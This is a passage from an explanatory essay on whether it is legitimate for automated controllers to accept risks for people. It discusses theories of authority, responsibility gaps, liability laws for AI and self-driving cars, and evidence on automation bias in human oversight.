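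Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but nobody can find anything without the software. The same dependence would be more dangerous in a chemical plant, where a controller might adjust forty settings at once to keep the reactor stable. Within a few years, the operators might be unable to judge whether the plant was safe to run with a failed sensor. The owners could still tell the neighbours that the controller was there to keep them safe. Danaher thinks people must be able to examine the factors a system relies on, not just know its general purpose. Trade secrets, machine learning and layers of interacting software all make that difficult.

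Danaher judges legitimacy by both procedures and results, and he does not conclude that governments should abandon algorithms. He acknowledges that algorithms may improve results and, if carefully designed, reduce some human prejudices. Loss of understanding then has to be weighed against those benefits. The neighbours could reasonably prefer a manager they understood if an opaque controller would prevent one death in a thousand years, but insisting on the manager would be very hard to defend if the controller would prevent five deaths a year.

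*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a response to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's duties. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so standards designed for human rulers may not apply to them. Even if this is true of the algorithm, the owners who installed it still have duties and the neighbours still have rights, and opacity can prevent the neighbours from finding out whether the owners have wronged them.

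### Raz and the case for deferring to a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential "service conception" of authority seems much more favorable to machines. Its main part, the "normal justification thesis", holds roughly that an official has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following the official's directives than by weighing those reasons yourself.

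On this view of authority, the official should base directives on reasons that apply to you, and you should let those directives replace your own judgement, not weigh them as one more consideration. Suppose a collision avoidance system picks the right manoeuvre in 98 of every 100 encounters and a pilot would pick it in 90. A pilot who follows the system only when they agree with it is still acting on their own judgement, so they will be right in only 90. To benefit from the system's accuracy, the pilot has to follow it even when it seems wrong.

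TCAS, the collision avoidance system in airliners, fits this theory well. Pilots already have a compelling reason to avoid a collision, and following the system helps them do so better than they could on their own. The normal justification thesis doesn't require the authority to be human. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies the theory to government use of AI and distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A system that estimates risks better than anyone else has theoretical authority about their size, but that alone doesn't give it practical authority over whether people should take them.

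In Raz's theory, authority varies from person to person, so a government may have it over most people on the safety of medicines but not over an expert pharmacologist. Authority also doesn't extend to matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. A machine that was better than you at choosing your spouse would still have no authority over whom you married. This limit may protect a patient's decision about risky surgery, but it is less help to someone living beside a chemical plant, who was never going to decide about the sensor personally. A town's residents might still invoke it collectively if they cared more about deciding for themselves whether to have the plant than about getting the best answer.

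Raz also holds that an authority is legitimate only if people can know that it is. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, takes this to mean that people can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and criticises the condition. Machines that accept rare risks would find it very hard to meet, because even a long safety record is weak evidence. A ship's controller could be better than any captain for decades before anyone could know it, and if Raz's condition is right, it would have no authority during that time.

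Critics think the theory leaves out how people come to have authority. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, by Star and Delmas, says Stephen Darwall would replace it with a "second-personal" account, which ties authority to a relationship in which people can hold one another accountable. If a financial adviser would manage your pension better than you do, you would be wise to take the advice, but the adviser has no standing to order you to save more or to blame you for refusing. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities in particular, because a dictator who made excellent decisions might pass it.

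Raz's theory is also hard to apply to imposed risk because it is about when people should follow directives. TCAS gives the pilots a directive, but the plant's controller exposes the neighbours to danger without telling them to do anything. The closest equivalent to his thesis would be that a machine may accept a risk for the neighbours if it serves *their* reasons better than any other decision-maker would. Their reasons probably include not wanting to face danger for someone else's profit. A controller that balances their safety against the owners' income, however accurately, is therefore acting partly on reasons that are not theirs. Raz's theory supports machines that protect the people who follow them much more strongly than it supports machines that endanger bystanders.

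### Can the public set the criterion and leave the rest to a machine?

A middle position is for people to set the risk criterion publicly and for machines to apply it. This gives the people exposed a say and keeps the machine's speed and accuracy. It also meets one of the conditions for avoiding domination, because effective rules that everyone knows would limit the machine's power.

Someone still has to choose the criterion. Requiring everyone's consent would let any resident of a town veto every car in it. Some philosophers instead imagine what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they disagree about the answer. John Harsanyi thought people would assume an equal chance of being anyone. With an equal chance of being any of the 10,001 people in Hansson's gas leak, they would face a risk of death of about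 9 in 100,000 if the factory sent the repairer and about 1 in 1,000 if it released the gas, so they would send the repairer. John Rawls thought people would make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to the gas leak, which is not the kind of choice he had in mind, his rule would favour releasing the gas, because no one would then face a 90 percent chance of death. Since the thought experiment doesn't settle which criterion to use, a vote or an authorised public body has to choose one.

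The middle position works best when the criterion is precise. The US government sets and publishes numerical limits on the danger from rocket launches, and voters can replace that government. People living near a launch site can find out how much danger the government allows and whom to blame if they think it is too much.

A public criterion works less well when it is vague. Neighbours of a British plant can look up the ALARP test, but if a machine chooses the disproportion factor, they can't tell how much the owners must spend on safety. The machine then makes much of the decision, even though the public chose the wording of the test.

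The hardest cases are those in which important values conflict and nobody foresaw the situation. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that in a hard choice neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. She calls such options "on a par". One sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. Suppose you can't decide whether to send the repairer or release the gas. If the options were equally good, learning that 9,900 people lived nearby instead of 10,000 would make releasing the gas the better choice, but most people who found the choice hard would still find it hard.

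Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and take responsibility for what they stand for. A controller that scores each option with a single number can't represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. It will choose the option with the higher score, however small the difference, although nobody has made the commitment that would justify the choice. Chang has argued that designers should build AI systems to recognise hard choices and involve people in them.

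That is good advice when there is time to follow it. When there isn't, people can sometimes make the commitment in advance. A town might decide publicly that no plant may order a worker into more than a 1 in 10 chance of death without the worker's consent. If the gas then leaked, the controller could ask the repairer to volunteer, and release the gas if the repairer refused. Ten people might die because of this rule, and many people would vote against it for that reason, but the people exposed would have had a say. Nobody can make such a commitment about a conflict they have not imagined, so the people exposed have their strongest claim to a human decision in unforeseen conflicts, when a person may also have the least time to make one.

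### What people think of machine decisions

Psychologists and political scientists have studied whether people see machine decisions as legitimate. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which participants disliked letting machines make life-and-death decisions in driving, medicine, law and war, even when the results were good. They objected less if the machine only advised a person.

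Starke and Lünich (2020) found a similar pattern in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, an online experiment with 572 people. They compared decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, and by both together. Participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for its process and its results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say.

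Both studies are older than the AI systems most people now use, so attitudes may have changed. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the UK and found that 88 percent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk to the public. That suggests a strong demand for control over machines, which is compatible with letting machines make some decisions. None of these studies looked at people living with a danger that a machine had accepted on their behalf.

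Even perfect evidence about public opinion would not show whether the decisions were legitimate. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which is whether people accept a power, from normative legitimacy, which is whether they ought to. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) criticizes theorists of automated decisions for often confusing legitimacy with public acceptance.

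The difference matters most when a small group bears the risk. In a town of 10,000 where 400 people live beside a chemical plant, 96 percent could approve of its AI controller while every person in danger opposed it. On Lazar's account, even unanimous approval in a survey would not authorise the controller, because authorisation requires a public act that the community can later withdraw, and answering a survey is not such an act.

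## Who answers for harm from a risk a machine accepted?

Even a controller that the public has properly authorised will sometimes hurt people. If it keeps the chemical plant running with a failed sensor and gas reaches the houses, the families will ask who is responsible. More than one answer can be correct, because a company may owe compensation without deserving blame, and a technician may have helped cause the leak without having had a duty to prevent it. When a machine made the choice, there may also be kinds of responsibility that nobody bears.

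### Four kinds of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsibility", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the harm as a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce it. Storms and software can both be causally responsible in this sense.

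*Role responsibility* means having had the job of preventing the harm. The job may be a task, a moral duty or a legal duty. Porter and colleagues think software can have tasks but not duties.

*Legal liability* means a court can punish someone or make them pay. To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the duty was meant to prevent.

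*Moral responsibility* comes in two degrees. A harm is *attributable* to people who helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. Others can fairly ask them for their reasons. They are also *accountable*, and deserve blame, if they fell short of a duty or of the care that people expect from one another.

Answering for harm from an accepted risk is often separate from being to blame for it, because a good decision can end badly. Suppose the ship in fog slows down, as its criterion requires, and still hits another vessel. At reduced speed, this happens about once in a million hours. The owner who approved the criterion should be able to explain it to the victims' families. If the explanation is sound, the owner has answered for the deaths without being to blame for them.

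### The responsibility gap

People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because they control it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this is unfair when the machine learns, because its makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

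The argument is weaker than it seems when applied to risk acceptance. Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these ships, and each spends 500 hours a year in fog at reduced speed. The company should expect a collision about every two years. It can't predict which ship will be involved or what that ship's controller will decide that day, but it knows roughly how often people will get hurt, and it chose to operate the fleet anyway. Foreseeing the rate seems enough to make the company answerable.

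A responsibility gap can still arise if the estimated rate is wrong for a reason nobody could have discovered. For example, the controller might fail to recognise a type of vessel that no test included. Even then, its makers knew in general that learned systems fail in unexpected situations. People who believe in the gap think this knowledge is too vague to justify blame, while their critics think the makers are answerable for choosing to release the system despite it.

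According to Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. He argues that if some human is responsible for the harm, there is no gap, and if no human is, the wish to blame someone is a mistake. That wish does seem mistaken after a landslide, but this is harder to accept when a company profited from deploying the machine that caused the harm.

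### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by the ethnography organisation EPIC, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

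Porter and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, had been negligent. Investigators also documented serious engineering failures, but prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one to bear criminal liability.

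Doctors face a similar danger when they act on an AI system's mistaken advice, because a patient can sue the doctor more easily than the software's developers. Crumple zones and responsibility gaps may therefore both arise from the difficulty of showing who upstream was at fault. The nearest person is then the easiest to hold responsible, whether or not that person had much control.

### A collision at sea

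Porter and colleagues use an imaginary accident to show how to trace responsibility more carefully. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship remotely and sees that it will hit a crewed vessel. Before the operator can change course, the communications link fails. The ship switches to its AI-based collision avoidance system, but heavy rain and salt have obscured its cameras. The system can't classify the obstacle in time, so the ship holds its course. The other vessel's crew expect the ship to follow the collision regulations and realise too late that it won't, and several of them die.

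The method is to label every event, starting with the causes, then add duties, liability and moral responsibility. An asterisk marks something the machine did or failed to do. Every party in the table helped to cause the collision.

| Party | Contribution | Duty to prevent it? | Liable? | Morally responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance system | Omission\*: did not classify the obstacle | A task only | Cannot be | Cannot be |
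| Communications provider | Omission 1: the link failed | Yes | If it maintained the service badly | Possibly |
| Remote operator | Omission 2: sent no control signal | Yes | Only if in breach of duty | Not for the signal, but possibly for failing to raise an alarm |
| Ship's owner | Omission 3: poorly maintained cameras | Yes | If maintenance was inadequate | Plausibly, since the danger was foreseeable |
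| Camera maker | Omission 3: cameras vulnerable to salt | Yes | If it ignored conditions at sea | Possibly |
| Shipbuilder | Decision 1: approved the system as safe to install | Yes | Yes, in the imagined lawsuit | Plausibly, depending on what it could foresee |
| AI developer | Supplied the system | Yes | If it did not allow for foreseeable conditions | Possibly |

The operator is the obvious candidate for a crumple zone, but could not have sent a signal without a link. Porter and colleagues also expect the victims' lawyers to be tempted to build their case on the cameras, because proving that salt covered a lens is much easier than tracing a classification error to someone's negligence. Liability can therefore depend more on what evidence is available than on who was at fault.

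Decision 1 is the risk acceptance. Someone at the shipbuilder judged the system safe enough even though it could never classify every obstacle. Porter and colleagues do not settle whether that judgement was reasonable, but the table shows where to look for an answer.

The accident involves a malfunction, so it is a fairly easy case. Suppose instead that the cameras were clean, and the system recognised the other vessel, correctly estimated a tiny chance of collision and applied a reasonable criterion in deciding not to slow down. Omission 3 disappears and the machine's omission becomes a decision\*. The shipbuilder and the owner still helped to cause the deaths and can still explain why they approved the system, but neither has breached a duty. A negligence claim would probably fail, and the families might get nothing.

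### Assigning liability in advance

Blame depends on what people knew and controlled, but a legislature can decide before any accident who will have to pay. The law already makes employers pay for many wrongs their employees commit, even when the employer is not at fault. A company that knows it will be liable for harm a machine causes can test the machine, buy insurance or decide not to use it. This weakens Matthias's complaint about unfairness, because the company accepted liability knowing that it could not predict everything the machine would do.

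Britain has gone furthest in naming who answers for such harm. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a self-driving car that "travels to an acceptably safe standard", so a minister accepts the risk at design time. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take general responsibility for keeping each authorised car up to that standard. The company must be of good repute and financial standing, and a public register records its name. If nobody in the car is in a position to drive, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey.

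The Act also protects the person in the driving seat, who commits no offence through the way the car drives while it is driving itself. This immunity ends if the car demands that the person take over and the time allowed runs out, but ministers must set rules to make that time long enough. The car must also cope safely if the person doesn't respond, and the person keeps the immunity for offences that result from the car's failure to do so. The immunity would not have helped the Uber driver, whose job was to monitor the road, because it covers only cars authorised to travel without anyone monitoring them.

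Under a separate British law of 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim, who does not have to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2024 scheme is not operating yet, because the minister can't authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft requires cars to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. It describes that standard through ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. The department rejected a numerical target, partly because Britain has too few self-driving cars to show whether they meet one. It also left explainability to other rules. According to the insurance brokers' association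 BIBA (2026), the consultation was to close in September and the statement was to go to Parliament in 2027.

California has passed a much narrower law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with that argument. It cites an attempt by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay a misinformed passenger $812.02.

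AB 316 creates no new liability, and plaintiffs must still prove their whole case. The final text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, lets defendants bring evidence about foreseeability. A company that can't blame the AI can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is Matthias's reason for thinking there is a responsibility gap. No court appears to have applied the law yet.

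The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further by treating software as a product and making manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were not careless. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume one if the victim can show that it is likely. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can escape liability in some cases by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence.

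These laws work best when the machine was faulty. Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a controller that accepted a reasonable risk may have met that standard. Of these laws now in force, only the British insurance rule clearly compensates people hurt when a machine accepts a reasonable risk.

### Is compensation enough?

Compensation matters a great deal to someone who can no longer work, or to a family that has lost its main earner. It can also make companies more careful, up to a point. Suppose the owner of the ship in fog must pay £2 million for each death, the value used earlier for preventing a fatality. With ten people aboard, expected damages are £50 an hour at full speed and £20 at reduced speed. Slowing down saves the owner £30 an hour in damages but costs £60 in delay, so it is cheaper for the owner to stay at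 full speed and pay for any deaths. British safety law, with a disproportion factor of 3, would require the ship to slow down. Ordinary damages therefore can't replace the duty to reduce risk, which stays with the owner whoever made the choice.

Paying for the harm also doesn't settle whether the choice was right. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance from the start that the controller had a fault making collisions ten times as likely. After one collision, the chance that it has the fault rises to about 53 percent. That is strong evidence of a fault, but there is still about a 47 percent chance that the controller was sound and the collision was bad luck. An insurer can pay the families without finding out which is true, while the rest of the fleet keeps sailing.

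Someone therefore has to investigate and justify the decision, as well as pay. The families may want this for its own sake, and if the owners have a duty to explain how their controller weighs danger, it would be strange for that duty to end when the danger kills someone. Whoever approved the controller can give this explanation without having made the run-time choice. They can say what criterion the controller applied, what evidence supported the approval, and whether it behaved as expected. If nobody can do this, compensation has not closed the gap.

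### Can a gap be welcome?

Danaher argues that people are sometimes better off without anyone to hold responsible. He is writing about tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and whoever decides must fail to meet one of them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel, with some justification, that they failed the other.

Danaher describes three ways of coping. People can deny that there was a real conflict, pass the choice to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Those who make the choice themselves may face lasting guilt and unfair blame. Passing it on moves the burden to another person, as Facebook does when its content moderators look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Danaher assumes that a machine feels no distress, so delegating the choice to one could relieve everyone. But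 this works only if people don't later insist on tracing the choice back to a human.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a choice doesn't remove responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself is agonising. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field, for example, are not responsible for where the boundary goes.

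This reply is weaker for imposed risk. Both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, who is a person and can give reasons. The families beside the chemical plant did not choose its controller. The owners chose it, and they profit from its decisions.

Many decisions to accept a risk are also not tragic in Danaher's sense. An owner weighing £60 of delay against the crew's safety may find the choice unwelcome, but the law deliberately places that burden on the owner. In Hansson's gas leak, described earlier, by contrast, a manager must either send a repairer to a likely death or release gas over 10,000 people, and would probably be haunted by either choice. If an automated controller decided instead, under a rule adopted beforehand, it would spare the manager that burden, and nobody would gain much from blaming the manager afterwards.

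However, the case for a gap is no reason to excuse the company if poor maintenance caused the leak, or to stop asking who adopted the rule. Danaher suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for serious unexpected harm without making any individual liable. This would help the families, but companies would have less financial reason to prevent the next leak unless the fund charged dangerous companies more.

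Danaher also considers the objection that programming a machine forces people to state their trade-offs, which makes a tragic choice harder to ignore. He concedes that this can happen, but points out that designers can instead build systems that combine many considerations without revealing how they weigh them. That might ease the designers' consciences, but it would leave the families unable to find out how the controller had valued their lives. In his earlier work on algocracy, Danaher himself warned that such opacity threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

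A company could also abuse the argument by calling an ordinary cost-saving decision a tragic choice and handing it to a machine. Danaher recognises this danger and wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. A company that held this discussion would have a record of who decided to delegate and why, and those people could be asked to justify the decision after an accident.

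## Does human oversight make the delegation legitimate?

The most common answer to worries about machine decisions is to keep a "human in the loop". The argument is that an operator who oversees the chemical plant's controller can catch its mistakes and must answer for its choices. How far this is true depends on what the operator does and how good people are at doing it.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

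*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions a person can hold. A person *in the loop* approves each decision. A person *on the loop* watches the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. A person *over the loop* sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance.

An operator in the loop must agree before a chemical plant keeps running with a failed sensor, while an operator on the loop can only object. Managers over the loop might read the log at the end of the month, which is too late to prevent a particular mistake but may prevent the next one. When machines act within seconds, as rocket destruct units do, people can realistically oversee decisions only before or after the event.

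Having a human approve every action is the strictest form of oversight, but it can defeat the purpose of using an AI agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she properly checks every reply, the agent saves her little time, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may not notice that it has shared confidential information until the harm is done.

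Baum and colleagues suggest that the human overseer should do most of her overseeing in advance. She would write down the agent's rules and values and when it must ask her, then inspect what it did and revise the instructions. They argue that she must then answer for the agent's actions even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

### What Article 14 requires

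Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as currently published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

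Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt even from that rule.

A controller that decides alone could therefore comply, as long as an operator could understand it and intervene. However, a chemical plant may have no safe state it can reach quickly, and an operator who can override the controller may fail to do so when it matters.

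*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers testing methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a control room has a stop button, but an inspector might have to stage faults in a simulator to find out whether the operator would press it in time.

Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, reads Articles 14 and 26 together as requiring that the developer build a system people can control and that the organisation using the system actually control it. An unofficial edition of *Article 14* lists the later starting dates the Commission proposed, December 2027 and August 2028, which would give providers some time to prepare.

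### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two conditions for meaningful control.

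The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A ship's controller could fail in the same way if it learned to slow down in the early morning because most of the fogs in its training occurred then. It would appear careful for months, then fail to slow down in an afternoon fog.

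The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control when an accident happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) adds that a company can't satisfy this condition by arbitrarily naming a safety driver or an engineer as the responsible person. That person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on it.

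Neither condition requires a person to approve decisions at run time. The ship could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, if it responded to the right reasons and someone ashore understood it well enough. But some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replied that people can control things from a distance in space and time, although they doubted that military procedures in 2018 were good enough to ensure such control.

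Control is also different from legitimacy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard meaningful human control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient, since people can fully control a system with bad goals. The chemical plant's owners could have excellent control of a controller that gives too little weight to their neighbours' lives. The definition of meaningful human control doesn't specify whose reasons the controller should track, and the neighbours would presumably want it to track theirs.

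Kozlovski also points out that the reasons may not favour any one option, as in Ruth Chang's hard choices. A controller can then respond to all of them and still have no answer, and a supervisor who approves its choice may be unable to explain why it was better than the alternative.

### How often do people correct machines?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green found that most of the research contradicted the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, because people tended to follow algorithms' bad advice and override their good advice.

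For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output could even make people trust it more when it was wrong. Green's review predates current AI models, and many of the tools it covers were simple risk scores. But more recent experiments have also found people accepting a machine's mistakes.

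*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

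Doctors who received sound recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, versus 76.1 percent for those who received the flawed set. Both groups had AI advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than trusting bad advice. Still, the doctors did not reliably catch the errors despite the training.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

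*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found much lower rates. The study compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They answered once, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

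When images were clear enough for participants to check the advice themselves, cadets switched their answers to match wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but Kahn and colleagues can't prove it, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

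The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

### When human review helps

Automation bias is not inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own jobs. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. But the doctors in Pakistan and the radiologists were also professionals doing familiar kinds of work, so expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

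Green reports one clear success. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. Supervisors had full discretion over which reports to pursue. The county also trained its staff and required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. It is hard to tell which of these arrangements helped staff override the errors.

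Green also cites evidence that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. Both groups in the aircraft experiment did this, which may be one reason few participants accepted wrong advice.

Review is less useful when the machine is better than the reviewer. Medical Economics reports on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. Green points out that organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts more accurately than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. A reviewer can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. According to Kahn and colleagues, this happened in 1988, when the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

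### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose the chemical plant's controller proposes 400 actions a day and an operator must approve each one. The reviews would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, or more than 33 hours at five minutes each.

Suppose also that four of the 400 actions are dangerous. With 30 seconds to review each action, the operator stops one of the four but also refuses eight harmless ones. The review therefore raises the number of mistakes from four a day to eleven (three dangerous actions that go ahead and eight needless refusals). It is still worthwhile if letting a dangerous action through is more than eight times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is likely if a refusal loses a few minutes of production, but less likely if it could upset the reactor.

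The operator has approved the other 391 actions, including three dangerous ones. These approvals probably do not amount to risk acceptance, because the operator has had no time to find out what the risk or the benefit is. In effect, the operator is following the rule "approve unless something looks obviously wrong". Whoever set the workload accepted the risk of three dangerous actions a day if they knew about it, and otherwise nobody accepted it.

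The operator's approvals may still satisfy a licence that requires a person's consent, and the operator could explain afterwards what procedure they followed. But the approvals do little to make it legitimate to impose the risk on the families beyond the fence, who did not choose the operator and cannot dismiss them. Even a very attentive operator would still be working for the people who profit from the plant.

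The operator could use the same 3 hours and 20 minutes to examine 20 actions for ten minutes each. That might be long enough to judge them properly, but someone would have to choose the 20. If software chose them, it would in effect be approving the other 380, and how far one machine can safely check another is a separate problem. The owners should then acknowledge that they have delegated those 380 decisions.

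The most advanced AI models are also becoming harder to oversee, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute.

### Is nominal oversight worse than open delegation?

Oversight is nominal when the overseer lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do the job. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, accuses organisations of using a human in the loop to "launder accountability", and proposes asking whether that person could competently and reliably change the outcome. Some would argue that nominal oversight is worse than openly letting the machine decide.

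Human oversight makes people less careful about the machine, which Green calls a "false sense of security". Suppose a plant's owners feel reassured because an operator checks the controller's actions, so they buy a cheaper controller that proposes eight dangerous actions a day instead of four. If the operator still stops a quarter of them, six go ahead, compared with four if the better controller had run with nobody checking it.

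The other reason is that nominal oversight hides who decided. Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. The investigators were at fault, but they also served as a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame that belonged to the people who had chosen the system. If the department had openly let the software decide, the obvious question would have been who approved it.

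Defenders of weak checks can reply that stopping one dangerous action a day is better than stopping none. Checks may also deter carelessness, because a supplier has more reason to test its controller if an operator might notice and report a fault. Deterrence works only if operators sometimes notice faults.

Another argument for oversight, that a human check leaves a record, is weaker than it seems. Constantino lists record-keeping as a separate requirement of the AI Act, so a high-risk system that decides alone should leave a record too. The operator's approval adds a name to that record, which could mislead investigators into thinking the operator had judged the action. The record would be less misleading if it also showed how long the operator spent and what information was on the screen.

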